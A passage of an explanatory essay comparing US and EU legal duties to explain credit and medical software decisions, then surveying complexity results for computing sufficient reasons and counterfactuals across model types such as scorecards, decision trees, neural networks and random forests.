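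The one report of a replacement is *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), which describes a Circular 2026-03 of 5 May 2026 that holds lenders fully responsible for explaining the decisions of complex models. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to the mortgage industry. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page shows no such circular, though it may not list circulars at all. The number and content are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two.

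### The EU's right to an explanation of credit checks

EU consumer credit law has its own explanation duty in Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention if the lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. She can then obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

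This right is broader than the GDPR's. If a loan officer makes a real decision of his own, the GDPR's right may not apply, but Article 18 still does because the check involves automated processing.

Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, so the right should now be available throughout the EU. But a directive works through national law, so if a country has not yet passed the necessary legislation, applicants there cannot normally enforce Article 18 directly against a private lender.

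The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The lender in the example could meet most of this requirement by showing the applicant the scorecard, her score of zero and the pass mark of three. That would take no searching, and she could work out which changes would get her the loan. The lender would have to describe the risks separately, such as the risk that an error in her credit file lowered her score. Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals don't contain that information, however much computation the lender uses to find them.

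### Software that advises clinicians

US medical law gives software developers an incentive to explain their products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps clinicians to diagnose or treat patients can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from other devices.
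- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner for a 76-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. To check the recommendation and decide whether to disagree with it, the doctor needs the program to show her those facts and the guideline that connects them to the drug, not just the drug's name.

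In its guidance on the exemption, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, intended patients and inputs. They should also summarise in plain language how the algorithm works, which data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The software should show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. A doctor can review this information without proof that the displayed facts guarantee the recommendation, or that no shorter list of facts would guarantee it.

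The FDA's 2022 version of the guidance also excluded software for urgent decisions, on the grounds that a clinician would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The limit is the clinician's reading time, so computing explanations faster would not remove it.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, because the statute requires it and the FDA cannot change that through guidance.

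Software that fails the test can still be sold as a device if its maker meets the FDA requirements that match its risk, which may include producing evidence from clinical trials. A developer can take this route if its model would take too much computation to explain. Congress made explanation and regulatory scrutiny partial substitutes, whereas a US lender cannot avoid giving reasons by showing that its model predicts defaults well. But explanation cannot replace scrutiny for some products, such as software that analyses X-rays, which does not qualify for the exemption however well its maker explains it.

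For software that does count as a device, the FDA has endorsed a looser standard of openness. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary transparency principles for machine-learning devices. The principles call for clear communication of a device's intended use, development and performance, and of its logic "when available". That qualifier suggests the regulators did not expect every developer to be able to explain a device's logic.

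### How developers built the tool

Another set of US rules covers how predictive tools were developed and tested. The federal health department certifies electronic health record systems, and many hospitals and doctors have financial reasons to use certified ones. From January 2025, the department's 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied as part of the system. This included the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, input features, steps the developer took to make it fair, performance, and any outside validation.

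A hospital could use this information to judge whether a tool suited its patients, but doctors could not learn from it why the tool flagged one patient and not another. The developer's costs come mostly from testing and record-keeping, so results about how hard it is to compute individual explanations don't apply to those costs.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, which it called "model card" requirements, as part of a wider reduction in its certification rules. The requirements never included a duty to explain individual results.

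EU device law also focuses on the product. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions normally falls into a risk class that requires an independent body to assess it. The manufacturer must validate the software and produce clinical evidence. The instructions must cover the software's intended purpose, intended patients and users, expected benefits, performance and remaining risks. The regulation does not require manufacturers or users to explain an individual result. A manufacturer cannot avoid device regulation by making its software's recommendations reviewable.

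The AI Act's transparency duty will give clinicians some help with device software that the Act treats as high-risk. The Act adds little for patients, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. If software contributed to a radiologist's misreading of a scan, the patient would usually depend on the radiologist for an explanation.

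The table below compares these rules. "Permitted" means this kind of explanation could help satisfy the rule, and "beside the point" means it would answer a different question.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it explains | Purpose | Minimal sufficient reason | Any sufficient reason | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Principal reasons for the lender's decision | Deter discrimination; help her improve her credit or correct mistakes | Permitted if it omits no principal reason | Permitted if it omits no principal reason and adds no false ones | Permitted in addition to the principal reasons |
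| FCRA key factors | Applicant whose credit score the lender used in refusing her | What lowered the score | Help her understand and check her score | Beside the point | Beside the point | Beside the point |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Consumer who asks | The creditworthiness check, including its logic, risks and effects | Let her respond and seek a review | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
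| US decision-support exemption (a condition, not a duty) | Clinician | Basis of a recommendation | Let the clinician judge it independently | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| FDA transparency principles (voluntary) | Clinicians, patients and others | Use, development, performance and, when available, logic | Safe and effective use | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| HTI-1 disclosures (removal proposed in December 2025) | Users of certified record systems | How developers built and tested a tool | Help users judge whether it is suitable | Beside the point | Beside the point | Beside the point |
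| EU Medical Device Regulation | Users of the device | Intended purpose, performance and risks | Safe use | Beside the point | Beside the point | Beside the point |

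## How hard it is to compute exact explanations

None of the credit or medical rules requires a minimum sufficient reason or the smallest counterfactual. A legislator could still require one, and a lender might try to satisfy a vaguer rule by computing one. Whether the lender could do so depends on the argument's second premise, that explanations of the required kind are infeasible to compute for some models.

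In its strongest form, the premise that exact explanations are hard to compute rests on theorems. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest sufficient reason for every decision of every decision tree, even though decision trees have a reputation for being easy to understand. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds the smallest counterfactual for a neural network, and none can always tell whether a proposed sufficient reason is in fact sufficient.

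### The definitions

Let f be the lender's model and x the applicant's file, which consists of n yes/no features. The result f(x) is a refusal.

- A set S of features is a *sufficient reason* for f(x) if f(z) = f(x) for every possible applicant z who has the same values as x on all the features in S.
- S is a *subset-minimal* sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason and no smaller set contained in S is one.
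- S is a *minimum* sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason and no other sufficient reason has fewer features.
- The *minimum change required* is the smallest number k for which some applicant z differs from x in k features and f(z) ≠ f(x). Such a z is a smallest counterfactual.

Every minimum sufficient reason is also subset-minimal, because removing an unneeded feature would make the reason shorter. But a subset-minimal reason may not be minimum, as "unsteady job and high debt" shows.

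These definitions are strict because "every possible applicant" includes combinations of facts that no real person has, and a single exception disqualifies a reason. Researchers have therefore also studied reasons that hold only with high probability, but these raise computational problems of their own.

### Dropping one fact at a time

A lender can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason with a simple procedure. The lender starts with all the applicant's facts, which guarantee her refusal, and tries dropping them one at a time. If the remaining facts still guarantee a refusal, the lender leaves the dropped fact out, and otherwise puts it back.

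Suppose the lender tries the missed payment first:

1. Without the missed payment, her unsteady job, high debt, long credit history and adequate income still guarantee a refusal. The missed payment stays out.
2. Without the unsteady job as well, the guarantee fails, because the lender would approve someone with the remaining facts who had a clean payment record and a steady job. The job goes back in.
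3. Without the high debt, the guarantee fails again, because the lender would approve someone with a clean payment record and low debt. The debt goes back in.
4. The credit history can go.
5. The income can go.

The lender ends up with "unsteady job and high debt" after five checks. If it instead tries removing the unsteady job first and then the high debt, it can drop both, because the missed payment still guarantees a refusal. It must then keep the missed payment, but it can drop the credit history and income. This order also takes five checks, but it gives "missed payment", which is the minimum sufficient reason.

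One pass through the facts is enough because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when facts are added to it. If the lender could not drop the unsteady job while more facts were in place, it still cannot when fewer remain. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, identify this property as the reason the method works, and note that the property fails for reasons that only have to hold with a given probability.

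With 100 features, the method needs 100 checks, but it doesn't guarantee a short answer. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and also anyone who has all of 99 other bad marks. If an applicant has all 100 and the lender tries dropping the missed payment first, it ends up with a reason made of 99 facts, none of which can be removed, even though the missed payment alone would have been enough.

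The lender could be sure of finding the shortest reason by checking each fact alone, then every pair, and so on. If the shortest reason contained ten of 100 facts, this could take about 19 trillion checks. Faster methods exist for some models and might exist for others.

### Why a check is easy for a tree and hard for a network

All of this assumes the lender can check whether a set of facts guarantees a refusal. How long the check takes depends on the model.

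The lender could write its rule as a decision tree. The tree first refuses anyone who has missed a payment, then approves anyone left who has a steady job. It refuses the remaining applicants if their debt is high and approves them if it is low. To check whether "unsteady job and high debt" guarantees a refusal, the lender crosses out the branches for a steady job and for low debt. Every endpoint it can still reach is a refusal, so the guarantee holds. If the lender fixes only the high debt, it can still reach the approval for applicants with no missed payments and a steady job, so the guarantee fails. The time this check takes is proportional to the size of the tree.

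A neural network combines its inputs through layers of simple units, many of which compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. It has no list of endpoints to inspect. A very small network can express the lender's rule. Each bad fact counts as 1 and each good one as 0, and h is the larger of 0 and (job + debt − 1), so h is 1 only if the applicant has both an unsteady job and high debt. The application is refused if payment + h is at least 1.

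*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) showed that such units can reproduce any logical formula in a network not much larger than the formula. This makes it hard to check whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason for a decision. The empty set of facts is a sufficient reason for a refusal only if the network refuses everybody. For a network built from a formula, checking this means checking whether the formula is true for all values of its variables, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. A fast way to check sufficient reasons for networks would therefore also solve that problem fast.

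It follows that finding even one subset-minimal reason for a network's decision is hard. The empty set is a reason for a refusal only if the network refuses everybody, and in that case it is the only subset-minimal reason. A fast method for finding any subset-minimal reason would therefore also show whether the formula was always true.

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) reports that, for any model that is quick to run, a lender can find one subset-minimal reason with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. This puts an upper limit on the difficulty, though each call may be slow in the worst case.

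The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of trees. Complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the model, and some rules that fit into a small network need an enormous tree. A lender that converted its network into a tree to make checks easier could end up with a tree too large to store.

### Scorecards, trees and networks compared

In the same paper, Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared three classes of model. The simplest were perceptrons, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as the lender's scorecard does. The second was free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The third was multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network.

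For perceptrons, the minimum sufficient reason and the smallest counterfactual both take polynomial time to compute, and the scorecard shows why. An applicant fails if she loses at least two of its four points. To find the minimum sufficient reason, the lender can rank this applicant's facts by how many points she loses for each and take them from the top until they guarantee a loss of two. The missed payment is enough by itself, since it loses her two points. To find the smallest counterfactual, the lender changes the facts in the same order until she passes. Clearing the missed payment leaves her one point short, and finding steady work makes up the difference. Because the points add up, replacing a fact with one that loses her more points never makes a reason weaker, so the lender doesn't need to try other combinations.

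For decision trees, finding the smallest counterfactual takes polynomial time, but finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete. For multilayer networks, finding the smallest counterfactual is NP-complete, and finding a minimum sufficient reason is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof about counterfactuals for networks uses a problem called vertex cover, which can be described in terms of loans. Suppose a lender recognises many optional safeguards and has a list of pairs of them, such as "guarantor or deposit" and "deposit or insurance". It approves a loan only if the applicant has at least one safeguard from each pair. An applicant with no safeguards wants to know the fewest she needs. For these two pairs, a deposit is enough, but in general the problem is NP-hard. A network can reproduce the lender's rule, so finding the smallest counterfactual for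 networks is at least as hard. Finding any counterfactual is easy, because the applicant can get every safeguard.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason for a network is harder still because checking each candidate reason is itself coNP-complete. The proof starts from a problem that the computer scientist Christopher Umans had shown to be complete for the second level. Given a formula that lists alternatives, such as "missed payment, or unsteady job and high debt", the problem is to decide whether k or fewer parts of one particular alternative guarantee that the whole formula is true. A sufficient reason might also use facts from outside that alternative, in which case the two problems would not match. The proof therefore replaces each outside fact with k + 1 copies, so that any reason that relies on it would exceed the limit of k.

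The paper also considers how hard it is to count the applicants a model would approve among those who share certain facts. Counting is easy for trees but #P-complete for perceptrons and networks, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. By contrast, minimum sufficient reasons are harder to find for trees than for perceptrons.

The hardness proofs already work for networks with a few layers, so these results do not show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. The researchers used a finer classification of difficulty to show that smallest counterfactuals are easier to compute for networks with six layers than for networks with 36. That result depends on a further unproved assumption and applies only to networks whose weights have limited precision.

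Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if answers to questions about its models are easier to compute. They don't insist that this is the right meaning of the word, since most definitions depend on what people find understandable. Under their proposal, a scorecard with 10,000 entries would be highly interpretable because a computer can sort the entries quickly, but an applicant could understand little of it.

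### Why the shortest reason is hard to find in a tree

It may seem odd that trees allow fast counterfactuals but not fast minimum sufficient reasons. The lender's tree has two endpoints at which it approves people. To reach one, this applicant would have to change her payment record and her job. To reach the other, she would have to change her payment record and her debt. That gives two lists of differences:

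- missed payment, unsteady job
- missed payment, high debt

The smallest counterfactual is the shortest list, and here both lists have two facts, so either one qualifies. A sufficient reason has to block both routes to approval, so it needs at least one fact from each list. "Missed payment" is sufficient alone because it is on both lists, and "unsteady job and high debt" is sufficient because it includes one fact from each.

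Finding the shortest list is easy however many lists there are, but finding the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every list is a covering problem, like the one about the safeguards. Such problems are often NP-hard. More encouragingly, *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) shows that a lender with a decision tree can compute all the subset-minimal sets of changes in polynomial time, because each of those sets is among the lists and there is only one list per endpoint.

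To prove that minimum sufficient reasons are hard to compute for trees, Barceló, Monet and colleagues had to show that hard covering problems occur in trees of reasonable size. They used the dominating-set problem. In an everyday version, villages are joined by one-way roads, with no route leading back to its starting village. A health service wants to open as few clinics as possible while ensuring that every village either has a clinic or has a road coming directly from a village with one.

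The proof turns the map into a decision tree with one yes/no feature per village:

1. List the villages so that every road runs from an earlier village to a later one.
2. Build a main path that tests the villages in reverse order, starting with the last. If the answer is yes, go on to the next village. If every answer is yes, the result is positive.
3. At the first village with a no, leave the main path and test the villages with roads leading directly to it. If at least one has a yes, the result is positive. Otherwise it is negative.

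When every village has a yes, the result is positive. A set of villages is a sufficient reason for this result if keeping their answers at yes guarantees it whatever the other answers are. If clinics in those villages would serve the whole map, the set is a sufficient reason. If any other answer changes to no, the first no belongs to a village outside the set. That village has a road from one inside the set, whose answer is still yes, so the result stays positive. If the clinics would leave some village unserved, the set is not a sufficient reason, because the result would be negative if that village and every village with a road to it had a no.

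The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets of villages whose clinics would serve everybody, and the minimum sufficient reason is the plan with the fewest clinics. In the paper's example with six villages, two clinics are enough. The tree's size is at most roughly the square of the number of villages, so a fast algorithm for finding minimum sufficient reasons in trees would also give a fast way to solve the clinic placement problem, which is NP-complete.

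### Models in which more of something never hurts

A model is monotonic if increasing a feature can only move its result in one direction. The lender's model is monotonic because an extra bad fact never turns a refusal into an approval. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues note in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) that practical applications often require monotonicity, and that researchers have built monotonic versions of many kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests.

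Monotonicity makes checks very easy. To find out whether "unsteady job and high debt" guarantees a refusal, the lender runs the model on the best possible applicant with those two facts, who has a clean payment record, a long credit history and an adequate income. If the model refuses her, it refuses everyone else with an unsteady job and high debt, so the lender does not need to look inside the model.

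The paper's algorithm runs the model twice for each feature, once with the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. In its example, a student's grade depends on the higher of two marks, one for an optional project and the other made up of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. She scored 10 out of 10 on the quiz and the exam and 5 on the homework, did no project, and got an A, which requires a 9. With a zero on the quiz she would have got a C, and with a zero on the exam an E, so both scores stay in the explanation. She would still have got an A whatever her homework and project marks. Her quiz and exam scores are therefore a subset-minimal sufficient reason for the A, which the algorithm found in eight runs of the model.

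A similar algorithm finds a subset-minimal set of changes, again with two runs per feature. A monotonic model with 100 features therefore needs 200 runs, even if it is a large neural network. But if the lender wants to list all the subset-minimal reasons, the problem becomes hard again. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that, for a model with N features, it is NP-complete to decide whether there are more than N/2 such reasons.

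The algorithms also don't find the smallest explanation, and the safeguards example shows that no fast algorithm can if P ≠ NP. That lender's rule is monotonic, since adding a safeguard never turns an approval into a denial, but finding the fewest safeguards that would get an applicant approved is NP-hard. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard too, because when an applicant with every safeguard is approved, the smallest set of those safeguards that guarantees approval is again the smallest set with at least one from each pair.

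### Comparing an applicant with past cases

A nearest-neighbour model classifies a case by finding the k most similar past cases and taking the majority outcome. Those cases can always be shown to the applicant as an explanation, without extra computation. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) that this is often impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features, because the applicant cannot tell which of them mattered. They therefore studied how hard it is to compute explanations based on features.

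The difficulty of computing an explanation depends on details of the model that look minor. If all features are yes/no facts and the model uses only the single most similar past case, checking a sufficient reason for a refusal is easy. For each past approval, the lender makes up an applicant who shares the facts in the proposed reason with the real applicant and matches the past approval in everything else. If the model refuses all of these made-up applicants, it will refuse everyone who shares the facts in the reason. The lender can also find a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time, but finding a minimum sufficient reason or the smallest counterfactual is NP-complete. If the model uses the three most similar cases instead of one, even checking a reason becomes coNP-complete, and finding a minimum sufficient reason moves up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

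When the features are numbers and the model measures similarity by straight-line distance, every explanation problem except finding the minimum sufficient reason can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed k. The points closer to one past case than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the approved region splits into flat-sided pieces that standard optimisation methods can search. The time still rises steeply as k grows.

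If the model uses city-block distance, which adds up the differences across features, finding the smallest counterfactual becomes NP-complete again, even with just one past approval and one past refusal. A regulator that asked only whether a lender used a nearest-neighbour model would not learn which explanations were hard to compute.

### Rule lists, forests and other ensembles

A decision list is a series of if-then rules that the lender applies in order, such as "if there is a missed payment, refuse; if the job is unsteady and the debt is high, refuse; otherwise approve". *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even one subset-minimal sufficient reason for every list, although a list looks at least as easy to explain as a tree. A list can contain any collection of refusal rules before its final "otherwise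 approve", and it can be very hard to tell whether any applicant could reach that line.

A random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees. Checking the vote can be hard even when each tree is easy to check. Suppose there are 100 conditions, each involving at most three facts, and each condition has its own small tree that votes to approve if the condition is met. Another 99 trees always vote to refuse. Approval takes 100 of the 199 votes, so an applicant must meet every condition. Deciding whether anyone could do so is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, so checking whether the forest refuses everybody is coNP-complete.

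*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) shows that deciding whether a given set of features is a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a forest's decision is as hard as any problem that combines a coNP question with an NP question. The lender has to show that the set guarantees the decision, which is the coNP question, and that the guarantee fails if any one feature is removed, which is the NP question. This is a worst-case result, and software can handle many forests in practice.

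Combining models can also turn easy questions into hard ones. Every question in the table below can be answered in polynomial time for a single perceptron. For ensembles of perceptrons, however, Artelt and colleagues report that finding the smallest counterfactual is NP-complete and finding a minimum sufficient reason is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Ensembles of decision diagrams have the same complexity.

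### Model classes and questions

In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, and "second level" means complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The nearest-neighbour rows assume a fixed k.

| Model class | Check a sufficient reason | Find one subset-minimal reason | Minimum sufficient reason | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, such as a scorecard | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
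| Decision tree or free decision diagram | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Monotonic model | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbour, yes/no features, k = 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, yes/no features, k = 3 or more | coNP-complete | Hard | Second level | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
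| Decision list | coNP-complete | Hard | Hard | NP-complete |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | Hard | Hard | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons or decision diagrams | coNP-complete | Hard | Second level | NP-complete |
| Multilayer neural network | coNP-complete | Hard | Second level | NP-complete |

How hard an explanation is to compute depends on both the model class and the question being asked. Counterfactuals are easy to compute for decision trees but hard for neural networks. Minimum sufficient reasons are hard to compute for decision trees. Some explanations are easy to compute for some neural networks. A monotonic network belongs in the third row as well as the last, and its subset-minimal reasons are easy to find.

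Finding the smallest explanation can also be hard even when it is easy to find a subset-minimal one, meaning one from which nothing can be removed without making it insufficient. This is true of decision trees, monotonic models and two of the three kinds of nearest-neighbour model. Even specialists can overlook the distinction. The overview by Artelt and colleagues lists minimum sufficient reasons as polynomial for decision trees and monotonic models, but the results it relies on concern subset-minimal ones. A policymaker who relied on that entry might require every lender that used a decision tree to give the shortest reason, believing that it could always be computed quickly.

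### Which of these a legal duty could need

Much of the research on minimum sufficient reasons assumes that shorter explanations are easier to understand, which Bassan and colleagues describe as well established. EU and US law also favour short explanations, but neither requires proof that an explanation is the shortest possible, and such a requirement would be difficult to enforce. *ExplAIner* (2026) builds on the decision-tree result to prove that it is hard even to confirm that a given sufficient reason is the smallest. If a lender gave a regulator a three-fact reason, the regulator might be unable to tell whether two facts would have been enough.

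A duty to give a subset-minimal reason is easier to defend. It would stop a lender from hiding "missed payment" among irrelevant facts, and lenders that use scorecards, trees or monotonic models could comply with little computation. It would not ensure that the reason was short, as the 99-fact example shows. The lender could rerun the method with the facts in different orders and send the shortest answer it found. Each rerun would add one check per feature.

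Hardness is most likely to affect the law when an explanation has to be checked (the first column of the table). Suppose a lender writes, "Your missed payment was enough by itself for us to refuse you." The lender can confirm this at once if its model is a scorecard, but confirming it is coNP-complete if the model is a neural network or a random forest. Finding that every applicant with a missed payment in a sample was refused would not rule out an exception.

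A lender can avoid the problem by listing principal reasons or giving a counterfactual, neither of which guarantees anything about other applicants. The second premise is therefore strongest against a law that requires a guaranteed reason from any model, or the smallest explanation from any model more complicated than a scorecard.

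## Whether approximate and probabilistic explanations are easier to compute

A lender that cannot guarantee the shortest reason or the smallest change could offer a less exact explanation. It could look for an answer that is nearly the smallest, give a reason that holds for most applicants instead of all of them, or score how much each fact contributed to the refusal. Some of these options take much less computation, but others are as hard to compute as the explanation they replace, and one is harder for decision trees.

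### Nearly the shortest reason

If the lender's model is a decision tree, the lender can quickly find a fairly short sufficient reason. A sufficient reason needs at least one fact from each approving endpoint's list of differences, so the lender can pick the fact that appears on the most lists, cross those lists off, and repeat until none remain. A textbook result on covering problems shows that, with m lists, the reason found this way has at most 1 + ln m times as many facts as the shortest one. For a tree with 1,000 approving endpoints, it is at most about eight times as long.

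The method can give a much shorter reason than dropping facts one at a time. If an applicant's missed payment is enough for a refusal, and her 99 other bad marks together are also enough, dropping facts one at a time can leave all 99 marks as the reason. The method picks the missed payment first, because it is on every list, and stops there.

A neural network has no endpoints to list, so a lender that uses one cannot apply this method.

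### Nearly the smallest change

Artelt and colleagues proved that counterfactuals can be hard even to approximate. They studied models that return a number, and looked for the input that minimises the sum of two terms: the squared gap between the model's output and the wanted output, and a penalty for changing the original input. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always gets within even an exponential factor of the lowest possible total. This holds for yes/no features and for three simple kinds of model: neural networks with one layer between input and output, models that average the outputs of many trees, and nearest-neighbour models.

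The exponential factor comes from the penalty for missing the wanted output. Suppose a lender has a long list of conditions, each involving three facts. Its model returns 0 if an applicant meets them all and at least a million if she does not, and the wanted output is 0. With 100 features, an applicant who can meet every condition needs at most 100 changes, so the lowest total of changes and penalty is at most 100. Any answer that fails a condition has a penalty of at least a million squared, or a trillion. An algorithm that always came within a factor of a billion of the lowest total would therefore have to find a way to meet all the conditions whenever one exists, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Each zero added to the million multiplies that factor by 100.

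In these cases nobody knows whether the model would approve anyone. A real lender usually does know, because it has records of applicants it approved. It can tell the refused applicant to match one of them on every feature. With 100 features, that takes at most 100 changes. Every counterfactual takes at least one change, so this one is at most 100 times as large as the smallest, and the exponential factor no longer applies.

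Finding a much closer counterfactual than that can still be hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a counterfactual within about ln n times the minimum distance for a network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about nine.

For yes/no features the gap can be far larger, even when an approved record is available. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose first 100 facts meet a long list of conditions, each involving three facts, and also anyone who has all of 9,900 other safeguards. An applicant who fails the conditions and has no safeguards could copy an approved applicant by getting all 9,900. If the conditions can be met at all, she needs at most 100 changes; otherwise she needs all 9,900. An algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 99 of the smallest number of changes would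 therefore determine whether the conditions can be met, which would solve 3-SAT. Adding safeguards widens the gap, so in the worst case copying an approved record comes close to the best guarantee that any fast method can offer.

The lender can still shorten the copied list by undoing changes one at a time, though the result may be far from the shortest.

### What Artelt and colleagues advise

Artelt and colleagues consider reasonably good counterfactuals acceptable in many applications, and say heuristics can be used there if someone checks that the heuristics satisfy the relevant regulations. When an application needs exact explanations, decision makers can consult the complexity results to see which explanations suit which models. Artelt and colleagues also want researchers who propose a new type of explanation to establish whether it can be computed efficiently and what determines how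 much computation it requires, such as the number of features or the size of the model.

That advice is sensible, but the inapproximability theorem supports it less than they suggest. The theorem shows that finding any route to the wanted outcome can be hard, a difficulty that a lender with records of approved customers rarely faces.

Artelt and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case, and they call for research on the average case. The analysis is limited to discrete features, so most questions about continuous ones, such as income in euros, remain open. They found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals, which allow for one change leading to another. For example, steady work might also let the applicant pay down her debt, but an ordinary counterfactual treats the two as separate changes. They call this lack of results "alarming" because people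 use counterfactuals to decide what to do.

### Reasons that usually hold

A *δ-sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's facts that leads to the same decision with probability at least δ when the other facts are filled in at random. An ordinary sufficient reason has δ = 1, and a lower δ allows some exceptions.

Suppose every fact is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. An applicant with an unsteady job is then refused with probability 3/4, because half the time she has missed a payment, and half of the remaining time she has high debt. "Unsteady job" is therefore a 0.75-sufficient reason. With no facts fixed, the probability of refusal is 5/8.

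These figures depend heavily on the assumed population. If only one applicant in ten had missed a payment and one in ten had high debt, an unsteady job would lead to refusal with probability 19%. A rule that set a value for δ would also have to specify which applicants to average over.

Probabilistic reasons can be much shorter than guaranteed ones. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least ten bad marks out of 20, and an applicant has all 20. A reason that guarantees refusal must cite ten of her marks, but any five lead to refusal with probability 94% if the other 15 are random. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that even a reason that leads to the same decision with probability 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the shortest guaranteed one.

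Probabilistic explanations are also much easier to check. To estimate how often a missed payment leads to refusal, the lender can draw random applicants with a missed payment and run the model on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, about 26,500 draws put the estimate within one percentage point of the truth with 99% confidence. The number of draws does not depend on how many features the model has or how complicated it is. For a neural network, by contrast, checking that a reason guarantees the decision is coNP-complete.

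### Why short probabilistic reasons are hard to find

A good probabilistic reason can be hard to find because adding a fact can lower the probability, whereas adding a fact to a guaranteed reason never removes the guarantee. A second refused applicant, for example, has missed a payment but has a steady job. With no facts fixed, the probability of refusal is 5/8. Fixing her steady job lowers it to 1/2, and fixing her missed payment as well raises it to 1.

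This can defeat the method of dropping one fact at a time. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes/no features. The model's answer is positive unless exactly two features are "yes", so five of the eight possible inputs get a positive answer, including the one with three yeses. Suppose δ is 5/8 and an applicant has three yeses. Dropping any one fact lowers the probability of a positive answer to 1/2, so the lender has to put it back. The lender ends up with a three-fact reason, although dropping all three facts at once would have met the standard.

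Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree and every δ. If the reason must guarantee the tree's decision, dropping facts one at a time finds a subset-minimal one quickly, so minimal reasons are harder to find under the weaker, probabilistic requirement. Finding a δ-sufficient reason with the fewest facts is also hard for every fixed δ.

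The simple method still works if a tree is monotonic, as the loan model is, because the lender can always shorten a non-minimal reason by dropping one of its facts. It also works for other monotonic models if the lender can count approvals quickly, which it cannot always do for networks. Subset-minimal and shortest reasons are both easy to find for trees whose branches share few features with the rest of the tree. Arenas and colleagues also had some success with SAT solvers, including on trees that recognise handwritten digits.

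Settling for a nearly shortest probabilistic reason does not help in general. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, showed that it can be hard to tell very good cases from very bad ones. For a tree with n features and any small ε, the two cases are:

- Some set of at most n^ε facts leads to the decision with probability at least 1 − ε.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε facts leads to it with probability even ε.

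With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, ten facts give 75% in the first case, but no set of fewer than 9,990 facts gives even 25% in the second. No polynomial-time algorithm can always tell such cases apart. The proof adds extra features, much like the 9,900 safeguards, to a hard tree, so that anyone who cannot find a short reason in the original tree has to fix nearly all the added features.

Kozachinskiy's theorem assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

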